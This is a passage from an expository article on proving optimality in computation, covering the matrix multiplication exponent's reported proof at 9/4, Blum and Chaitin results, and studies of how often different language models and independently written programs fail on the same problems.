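Another result in the collection concerns sphere packing, the problem of filling as much of space as possible with equal spheres. A known duality method turns any function that meets certain conditions into an upper bound on the packing density. In dimensions 8 and 24, mathematicians had already found functions whose bounds equal the density of the best packings.

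In high dimensions $d$, the best general upper bound on density had been about $2^{-0.5991d}$ since 1978. OpenAI's model improved it to about $2^{-0.6044d}$. In 1,000 dimensions, that lowers the bound by a factor of about 40, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. The model also proved that the method it used can't give a better exponent, though a different method might still prove a tighter bound.

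### Short certificates may not exist

For any problem with finitely many candidates, a list of every candidate and its score is a certificate of optimality. But the list may be too long to produce, and there is good reason to think that some problems have no short certificate.

When choosing points in an arbitrary network so that no two are adjacent, a valid choice of 50 points is itself a short proof that such a choice exists. Proving that none exists looks much harder. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable proof, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

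Suppose that every network had a short certificate of optimality. To prove that a network has no valid choice of 50 points, someone could present its largest valid choice, which has at most 49 points, and the certificate for it. Every "no" answer would then have a short proof. Every question in NP translates into a question about choosing points, so "no" answers to all of those questions would also have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP.

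Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows that such expectations can be wrong. Even if the two classes differ, many individual problems have short certificates, as the rings do.

Harder's method of producing certificates can quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Its certificates took 24 steps for five inputs, 212 for seven, 11,934 for nine and 12,659,079 for eleven. He notes that this is consistent with double-exponential growth, though four values are too few for a firm prediction. A better method might give much shorter certificates.

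### Fastest and shortest programs

Some problems have no optimal program to certify. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for any speed-up, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be sped up by that much. For example, there is a problem for which, given any program that takes $t$ steps, another program takes at most $\log t$ steps on all sufficiently large inputs. That program can be replaced by a still faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

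Blum's proof constructs such a problem from a numbered list of all programs. If program $i$ finishes input $n$ in fewer than $h(n-i)$ steps, where $h$ is a very fast-growing function, the construction sets the correct answer for some input to differ from the program's answer. Every correct program $i$ therefore takes at least $h(n-i)$ steps on all large inputs.

But a new program can beat any one of them, say program $i$. It stores a finite table of what happens to the first $k$ programs on the list and simulates only the later ones, whose time limits are much lower. If $k$ is large enough, the new program is faster than program $i$ by the required amount. The problems this produces are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that a familiar problem such as 3SUM has no fastest algorithm.

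Shortest programs always exist, since lengths are whole numbers, but proofs that they are shortest mostly don't. Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal theory that proves only true statements can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output. Suppose that a program of 100,000 bits can list all the theory's proofs. Extend it slightly, so that it:

1. searches for a proof that some program longer than a million bits is the shortest for its output;
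2. runs the program it finds and prints the same output.

The extended program is only a little longer than 100,000 bits. If its search succeeded, it would print the output of a much longer program that supposedly has no shorter equivalent, which is a contradiction. So the theory can't prove that any program longer than a million bits is the shortest for its output. There are only finitely many programs up to that length, so the theory can prove only finitely many cases. A stronger theory may prove more, but still only finitely many.

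Chaitin's theorem doesn't conflict with Ullrich and Hack's proofs. Their programs contain no loops, so they all stop, and a search can test every shorter one. The theorem concerns languages that can express any computation, in which some programs run forever and no general test can identify them all.

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is close to the best possible method for finding outputs that a verifier can check. It runs every program at once and gives each $\ell$-bit program about $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. If an $\ell$-bit program finds a valid output in $t$ steps, including the check, universal search finds one in about $2^{\ell}t$ steps.

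The factor $2^{\ell}$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is optimal up to a constant factor. For a program of only 100 bits, the constant is about $10^{30}$. The search also doesn't show which program is fastest, or whether anyone could improve an existing program. If it were used to look for three non-adjacent points in the ring of five, it would run forever without reporting that there are none, although it would eventually find a proof of this if it were used to look for one.

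## The matrix multiplication exponent, from record to proved value

The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ at which the number of operations can grow. For 57 years people, and later AI systems, lowered the record upper bound on $\omega$ without proving that it was the exact value. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the latest record, 9/4, is exact.

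Strictly, $\omega$ is a limit. Algorithms can get as close to it as anyone likes, but perhaps none reaches it.

### From 3 to 9/4

An algorithm that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices has to output $n^2$ entries, so $\omega$ is at least 2. The schoolbook method shows that it is at most 3.

Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and do the same inside each block. Doubling $n$ then multiplies the work by seven, which gives an exponent of $\log_2 7$, or about 2.807. In general, a method of this kind that multiplies $m \times m$ matrices with $r$ multiplications shows that

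$$\omega \le \frac{\log r}{\log m}.$$

AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices give an exponent of 2.792. The lower exponents in the table come from more elaborate constructions, most of which refine Strassen's laser method.

| Date | Upper bound on $\omega$ | Method | Lower bound on $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Schoolbook | 2 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen | 2 |
| 2021 | 2.37286 | Laser method | 2 |
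| 2024 | 2.371339 | Laser method | 2 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Laser method, with help from AlphaEvolve | 2 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI, polynomials | 2 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI, polynomials | 2 |
| 24 November 2026 | 2.25 | | 2.25 |

OpenAI's two manuscripts, released in October, lowered the bound by 0.12. The 2021 record, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had improved on the previous one by 0.00001, and the bound fell by another 0.0017 over the next five years. Someone who had seen only those earlier numbers could reasonably have guessed that the optimum was about 2.37.

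Most experts instead expected $\omega$ to be 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described "exponent two" as the goal of the field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it. He writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument for 2, and that he had none for a larger value either. Many experts had mistaken the obvious lower bound for the optimum, whereas with 3SUM they had mistaken the record for it.

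### How polynomials give 9/4

The proof of the upper bound starts from a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications. If two polynomials have $L$ coefficients each, their product has $2L-1$ coefficients, so its values at $2L-1$ distinct points determine it. Each of these values is the product of the two polynomials' values at that point. This method therefore takes $2L-1$ multiplications, not counting those by fixed constants, while multiplying every pair of coefficients takes $L^2$.

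In the simplest case, where a single number multiplies a list of numbers, multiplying polynomials is the same as multiplying very thin matrices. OpenAI's proof uses this overlap to turn faster polynomial multiplication into faster matrix multiplication.

OpenAI's proof shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit construction four weeks later. Suppose the task is to multiply one polynomial $A$ by each of the polynomials $P_1, \ldots, P_{c+1}$. Form the $c$ combinations $E_j = P_j - zP_{j+1}$, where $z$ is the variable, and multiply each by $A$. Adding the results with suitable shifts cancels everything in the middle. With $c = 3$, for example,

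$$AE_1 + z\,AE_2 + z^2\,AE_3 = AP_1 - z^3\,AP_4.$$

If $c$ is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate ranges of powers, so one can read off $AP_1$ and then work out the others in turn. This gives $c+1$ products from $c$ multiplications, but each $E_j$ has one more coefficient than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving.

The real gain comes from the empty range between the two remaining products. Following an idea of OpenAI's, Pass fits the middle coefficients of one more product into it without making any $E_j$ longer. Now $c$ multiplications give $c+2$ outputs. Repeating the trick in many variables, and exchanging the roles of the inputs and the output, turns it into a method for matrices that reaches any exponent above

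$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

The 3 comes from the extra length of the polynomials and the 2 from the extra outputs. With $c = 10$ the formula gives 2.367, already below the record of August 2026. With $c = 100$ it gives 2.261, and as $c$ grows it approaches $\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{3}{2} = \frac{9}{4}$.

The result is a method of the same form as Strassen's, but for blocks of some enormous fixed size. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that nobody will run it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had also given an explicit algorithm three days earlier.

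OpenAI's theorem was about complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Houxi Lü extended its key step to number systems such as binary arithmetic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) then proved the bound over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

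Amanov and colleagues also treat rectangular matrices, following work by Uznański. The product of an $n^2 \times n$ matrix and an $n \times n^2$ matrix has $n^4$ entries, and the new methods compute them in $n^{4+\varepsilon}$ operations for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Producing $n^4$ entries takes at least $n^4$ operations, so the new upper bound immediately proved that the exponent 4 is optimal. For square matrices, the exponent was still known only to lie between 2 and 2.25.

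### A barrier for the method

On 12 October Big O Speedrun listed no improvement on 9/4, although people and AI agents had already beaten the October bounds for 3SUM, integer multiplication and the Fourier transform. Six days without an improvement is very weak evidence of optimality. Ten days later Amanov and colleagues gave a better explanation by proving that this kind of argument can't give a bound below 9/4.

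Their version of the proof has five ingredients, each of which turns some multiplication problems into others, and a few rules for combining them. There are infinitely many ways to combine them, so nobody could try them all. Instead they constructed a function $F$ that gives every combination of problems a number, with these properties:

- $F$ gives $r$ separate multiplications of numbers the value $r$.
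- $F$ gives the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices the value $n^{9/4}$.
- No ingredient or rule can turn a problem into one with a higher value.

If some combination produces an $n \times n$ matrix product from $r$ multiplications, then $r$ must be at least $n^{9/4}$. The function serves the same purpose as the constraint weights in the ring of five points, and Amanov and colleagues call it a "dual certificate".

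A result like this is a method barrier. It covers every algorithm that a given set of techniques can produce, including those nobody has found, so it is much stronger than a comparison with known algorithms. But it shows optimality only relative to those techniques. A new technique could give a bound below 9/4 if it violated one of the inequalities that $F$ obeys.

Newer methods have passed earlier barriers to lowering the upper bound on $\omega$. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an August 2026 summary of the problem, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2015 that one form of the laser method can't give a bound below 2.3725, and that broad generalisations of it can't give one below about 2.3078. Both theorems are correct, but they apply only to those methods. A less symmetrical version of the laser method passed the first limit, and OpenAI's polynomials passed the second.

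So in October there was no strong reason to think that 9/4 would be different. Amanov and colleagues noted that $\omega$ would be exactly 9/4 if $F$ agreed, on the problems in their proof, with a function that obeys the third property for every possible conversion, not only for their ingredients. They didn't know whether it did.

### The lower bound

Before November 2026, the best lower bounds on the number of multiplications were constant multiples of $n^2$, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about $2.5n^2$. A constant factor doesn't change the exponent, so nobody could prove more than $\omega \ge 2$. Aaronson hadn't expected proving any larger bound to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ, and the existence of a proof surprised him more than the value 9/4 did.

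OpenAI's manuscript of 24 November runs to 111 pages. Maier outlines its argument, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Take a network of small components, each connected to at most three bits, that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Such networks exist, because one can sort the list and compare neighbours.
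3. Use the fast algorithm to compress the network, and repeat, so that its cost per bit of input keeps falling.
4. A separate theorem shows that the cost per bit can't fall below a fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them.
5. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so the supposed algorithm doesn't exist.

Most of the manuscript is about step 3, which assigns each multiplication problem a number that behaves like a distance. In matrix multiplication, three indices link the two inputs and the output, and they form a triangle. The critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which produces the ratio 9/4.

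The argument derives something impossible from any algorithm that is fast enough. Because it doesn't depend on listing algorithms or sorting them into types, it also covers techniques that nobody has invented. It resembles the reductions of fine-grained complexity in form, but those started from the false assumption that 3SUM or APSP was hard, while the corresponding statement here, step 4, is a theorem.

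Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed a separate consequence of Step 4 for Boolean circuits, the standard model of computer hardware. It implies that a circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list, by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the list's length. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear.

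### The model behind the theorem

As with the shortest sorting programs, the result covers only the programs that its formal statement allows. According to Maier, the statement that OpenAI formalised in Lean concerns straight-line programs, which carry out a fixed list of steps without loops or branches. Each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two values, which can be constants, inputs or earlier results, and counts as one operation. The outputs must equal the entries of the matrix product exactly, as polynomials in the inputs. The theorem is that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field.

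These programs can't divide, but Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The restriction to exact arithmetic on whole entries matters more, because the theorem doesn't apply to programs that return rounded answers or work on the binary digits of the entries.

Within this model the result is secure. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which has 257,771 lines excluding the standard library. On 5 December two separately written checkers accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Go Check Yourself also proved in Lean that the bound in step 4 carries over to Boolean circuits. The proof shows that the power of the logarithm is above zero but doesn't give its value.

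### Small matrices

Because the exponent ignores constant factors, it says little about any particular size.

OpenAI's manuscript does include a bound for each size, which the Lean proof leaves out. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least

$$\frac{n^{9/4}}{2}$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For $n = 4$ this is 11.3, so at least 12. The best known schemes use about 48. Waksman's method from 1970 uses 46, but it relies on the rule that $ab = ba$, which can fail when the entries are themselves matrices, so it doesn't work on blocks.

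At this size the bound is weaker than a much simpler one, which is that the product's 16 independent entries require at least 16 multiplications. The new bound exceeds $n^2$ only when $n$ is above 16, and $2.5n^2$ only when $n$ is above 625.

The exact exponent implies that any scheme for 4×4 matrices that also works on blocks, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's do, needs at least 23 multiplications. If 22 were enough, repeating the scheme on blocks would give an exponent of $\log 22/\log 4$, or about 2.23, which is now known to be impossible. Bläser's older bound, $2.5n^2 - 3n$, is stronger and gives 28.

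For schemes that work on blocks in ordinary arithmetic, these bounds allow the minimum number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices to be anywhere from 28 to 48, so AlphaEvolve's 48 is a record that hasn't been proved minimal. Even 3×3 matrices "haven't been fully solved yet" (Quanta Magazine, 2024), and knowing the exponent would not solve them.

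## How often different language models fail in the same way

When nobody has proved that a record is optimal, failures to beat it can count as evidence that it is. But if ten models from different companies all fail, that amounts to ten pieces of evidence only if the models fail independently. Several recent studies have measured how independently different models fail.

### Shared wrong answers and joint failure

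*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. They miss 12 of the same questions, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, so joint failure is 12 out of 28, or 43%. Error agreement is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

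Error agreement harms voting. If one of five models is right and the other four agree on a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins. A sound verifier would reject the wrong answer and keep the right one. But if all five models give different wrong answers, error agreement is zero and the verifier still has nothing to accept. The limit on verified selection is therefore the co-failure rate, the share of problems on which every generator in a group fails.

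### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest study is about error agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets:

- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face;
- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard;
- ratings by 20 models of how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs.

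Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The actual rate, averaged over all pairs of models, was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those shared features. Company, architecture, size and accuracy together explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement, depending on the dataset. Some of the remaining variation is hard to explain. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and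 Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some models favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which keeps each model's pattern of wrong choices and shuffles only which questions they fall on. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models missed, too few for a statistically significant result.

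Accurate models also agree a lot simply because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two independent models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they agree on about 81.3%. If the real models agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is about 0.52. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

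Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. $\kappa$ rose with accuracy, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding. Both results come from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

The figure for forecasting is even higher, though harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

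But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on every question. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore come from the events themselves. The comparison with people is fair only if both figures were calculated the same way.

### Voting and verified selection

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

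| Method | Share correct | Questions correct, out of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 15 models | 0.843 | 257 |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 276 |
| At least one model right | 0.984 | 300 |

The vote did worse than Gemini alone. On 43 questions, at least one model had the right answer but the vote didn't choose it. A sound verifier would have picked the right answer on all 43, but no such verifier exists for Colombian law.

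With four options, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one right answer on about 98.7% of questions, so the 98.4% doesn't show that the models make up for gaps in each other's knowledge. Of the five questions that every model missed, two had an option such as "both" or "none" as the right answer, one depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and Manrique and colleagues class the other two as ambiguous or contested. These five questions therefore aren't good evidence of a shared blind spot.

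Majority voting also did poorly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On a hard multiple-choice test, the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Different models wrote noticeably different code, yet their programs failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems with every test passed from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from a single model, the figure was below 30%.

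Nogueira and colleagues considered problems unsuitable for their study if most programs failed them. This is reasonable for a study of voting, but those problems matter most for studying how often models fail together.

### Problems that every model misses

More correlated errors don't have to mean more joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept it with probability

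$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each err on 20% of claims. Both err on 4% of claims if their errors are independent, and on 12% if the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.5. If a newer pair each err on only 10% of claims but $\rho$ is 0.7, both err on 7.3%, which is still less than 12%. So better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still leave fewer problems unsolved.

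The formula also explains why switching to another company's model may help little. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 open-weight models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, that share rose slightly.

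Chen points out that for three or more models, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine how often all of them do. Suppose three models each fail half of all problems, and any two of them both fail a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. All three might solve a quarter of the problems, with exactly two failing on each of the others, so that all three never fail on the same problem. Or all three might fail on a quarter of the problems, with exactly one failing on each of the others. Both cases match the figures for single models and pairs, so the co-failure rate has to be measured directly.

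Chen found that how often language models all fail the same question depends heavily on the question's format. On 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models got each question right. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and had a panel of five language models grade the free answers. Of the 79 questions with complete grades, every model failed the same 10, or 12.7%. The second figure is more relevant to the search for a proof or a program, which also has no list of options to choose from.

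These are the co-failure rates from tasks that are closer to search:

| Task | Source | Models | Problems | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Chen | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming contests | Chen | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Human-written puzzles | *Puzzling-Bench* | 9 | 193 | 17 (8.8%) |
| Formal specifications for programs | *Verus-SpecGym* | 3 | 581 | 95 (16.4%) |

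The rows aren't comparable with each other, since the difficulty and the number of models both vary, and most of the counts are small.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested the most recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the puzzles overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. The models mostly solved plain riddles, and the unsolved puzzles tended to have information hidden in their presentation.

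In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), models turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications. Three different models solved 486 of the 581 problems between them, while three runs of a single model, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 439. The difference suggests that variety helps, but some of it may be because one of the other models was better at the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 problems that neither of the other two solved.

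A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but a good applicant whom all the models underrated would also have got no interview.

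### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A search for a better construction starts with ideas, and there is some evidence that different models have the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' meanings by cosine similarity. Answers by different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

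Among other requests, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a poor comparison, because answers to different requests have no topic in common. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that these already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The objection is strong, but it doesn't remove the whole effect, because pairs of answers to the same request passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Neither study has a usable human comparison, which matters because people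 have long compared time to a river too.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. The rest were spread across many less common comparisons, including a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher, and did not form a second cluster. In the 2,150 older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river, and the labels covered 144 different comparisons.

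A search with a verifier needs the good idea to turn up only once, so the tail of rare answers matters more than the average. Repeats of the most common idea waste money but do no other harm. Average similarity is a poor predictor of whether the good idea will turn up. Much of the tail came from only five models, which tended to list several metaphors instead of choosing one.

Changing the prompt can make models give the most common idea less often. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most language models would say and do something else. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. So these prompts seem to spread the samples more evenly over ideas the models already had, which helps with the sampling gap but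 perhaps not with the blind-spot gap.

### From benchmark questions to record searches

These results are enough to reject the simplest argument from many failures, which multiplies the models' failure rates together. The weakest model on the Colombian benchmark failed 42.3% of the questions. If all 15 models had failed that often and independently, they would all have missed the same question about once in 400,000 questions, but they all missed the same five out of 305. Some of those five were badly posed, but the argument still fails because an open problem can be badly posed too, as the uncertainty inequality was when four search methods all stopped at the same value.

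These co-failure rates don't apply directly to record searches, however. Many of them come from one attempt per model, while a search may make thousands. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex solved between 56% and 58% of the problems in each run, but 76% in at least one of three runs. A model can therefore solve many of the problems it misses once, and a co-failure rate from single attempts includes bad luck as well as real blind spots. More attempts would lower the rate, and the problems still unsolved would be better evidence of a shared blind spot.

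Benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, whereas record searches give it a score. Two generators can both miss the optimum while one gets much closer, and a correlation between their right-or-wrong results doesn't measure how far short they both fall.

The most serious limit of benchmarks is that somebody already knew the answer to every question. For an open problem, nobody can count the generators that missed the best output until someone finds that output or proves a bound. The eight AI searches for sets with many sums and few differences used models from several companies. All eight fell far short of what is possible, and nobody could have known how far until the proof of July 2026.

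## Why separately built generators miss the same solutions

The eight AI searches for sets with many sums and few differences may have fallen short because the best sets are hard for any generator to find, or because something the searches shared, such as training text, ancestor models, prompts or tools, led them all away from those sets. Both causes can produce the same record of failures. Adding another company's model probably won't help much if the sets are hard for any generator to find, but a generator made in a different way might succeed at once if the cause is something the searches shared.

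### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method's expected reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

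Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

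The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those.

Attending the same university doesn't explain the shared faults, because all of those found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The students also named much the same parts of the task as the hardest. One of these parts was deciding whether three points lie on a line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

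But the same mistake doesn't always cause the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer works with limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed together on only eight tests.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with AI in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with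 about 115 if they had failed independently.

Most of these failures seem to come from one mistake in geometry. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. Programs from different agent systems and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system.

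Six of the students' programs and 27 of the agents' never failed, so no test in either experiment made every program fail. The experiments show that failures cluster, which makes voting less reliable, but not that the whole group shared a blind spot.

### Difficulty that varies between problems

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can cluster even when the programmers have no contact at all. Take a population of generators, and let $\theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen one fails on a particular problem. Two generators chosen independently both fail on that problem with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over all the problems gives

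$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $E$ is the average and $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of how much $\theta$ differs between problems. Independence would give only $E[\theta]^2$. The two agree only if every problem is equally hard. When $\theta$ is 0.5 for every problem, for instance, two generators both fail 25% of the time, exactly as independence predicts.

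Now suppose that 90% of problems are easy, with $\theta = 0.01$, and 10% are hard, with $\theta = 0.9$. A single generator fails on 9.9% of problems on average. Two generators both fail on 8.1%, about eight times the 0.98% that independence predicts. The difference grows quickly with more generators:

| Generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
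| 2 | 0.98% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00095% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.000000009% | 3.5% |
| 20 | about $10^{-18}$% | 1.2% |

A single failure raises the chance that the problem is hard from 10% to 91%, so the next generator fails with a probability of 82% instead of 9.9%. If $\theta$ were exactly 1 for some problems, no number of generators from this population would solve them.

The generators in this example don't share information or affect one another. So differences in difficulty would be enough to make different companies' models fail together more often than independence predicts, and that pattern alone isn't evidence of common training.

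But $\theta$ depends on the population as well as the problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a different way of developing programs would make different problems hard. If every model in the population learned from text that lacks an idea, $\theta$ will be high for problems that need that idea, even if they are easy for someone who knows it. Some of what the formula treats as difficulty may therefore come from shared training.

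Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to generators made by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own failure probability for each problem, and one generator from each method gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}$, is positive if the same problems tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if problems that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failure rarer than it would be if the methods failed independently.

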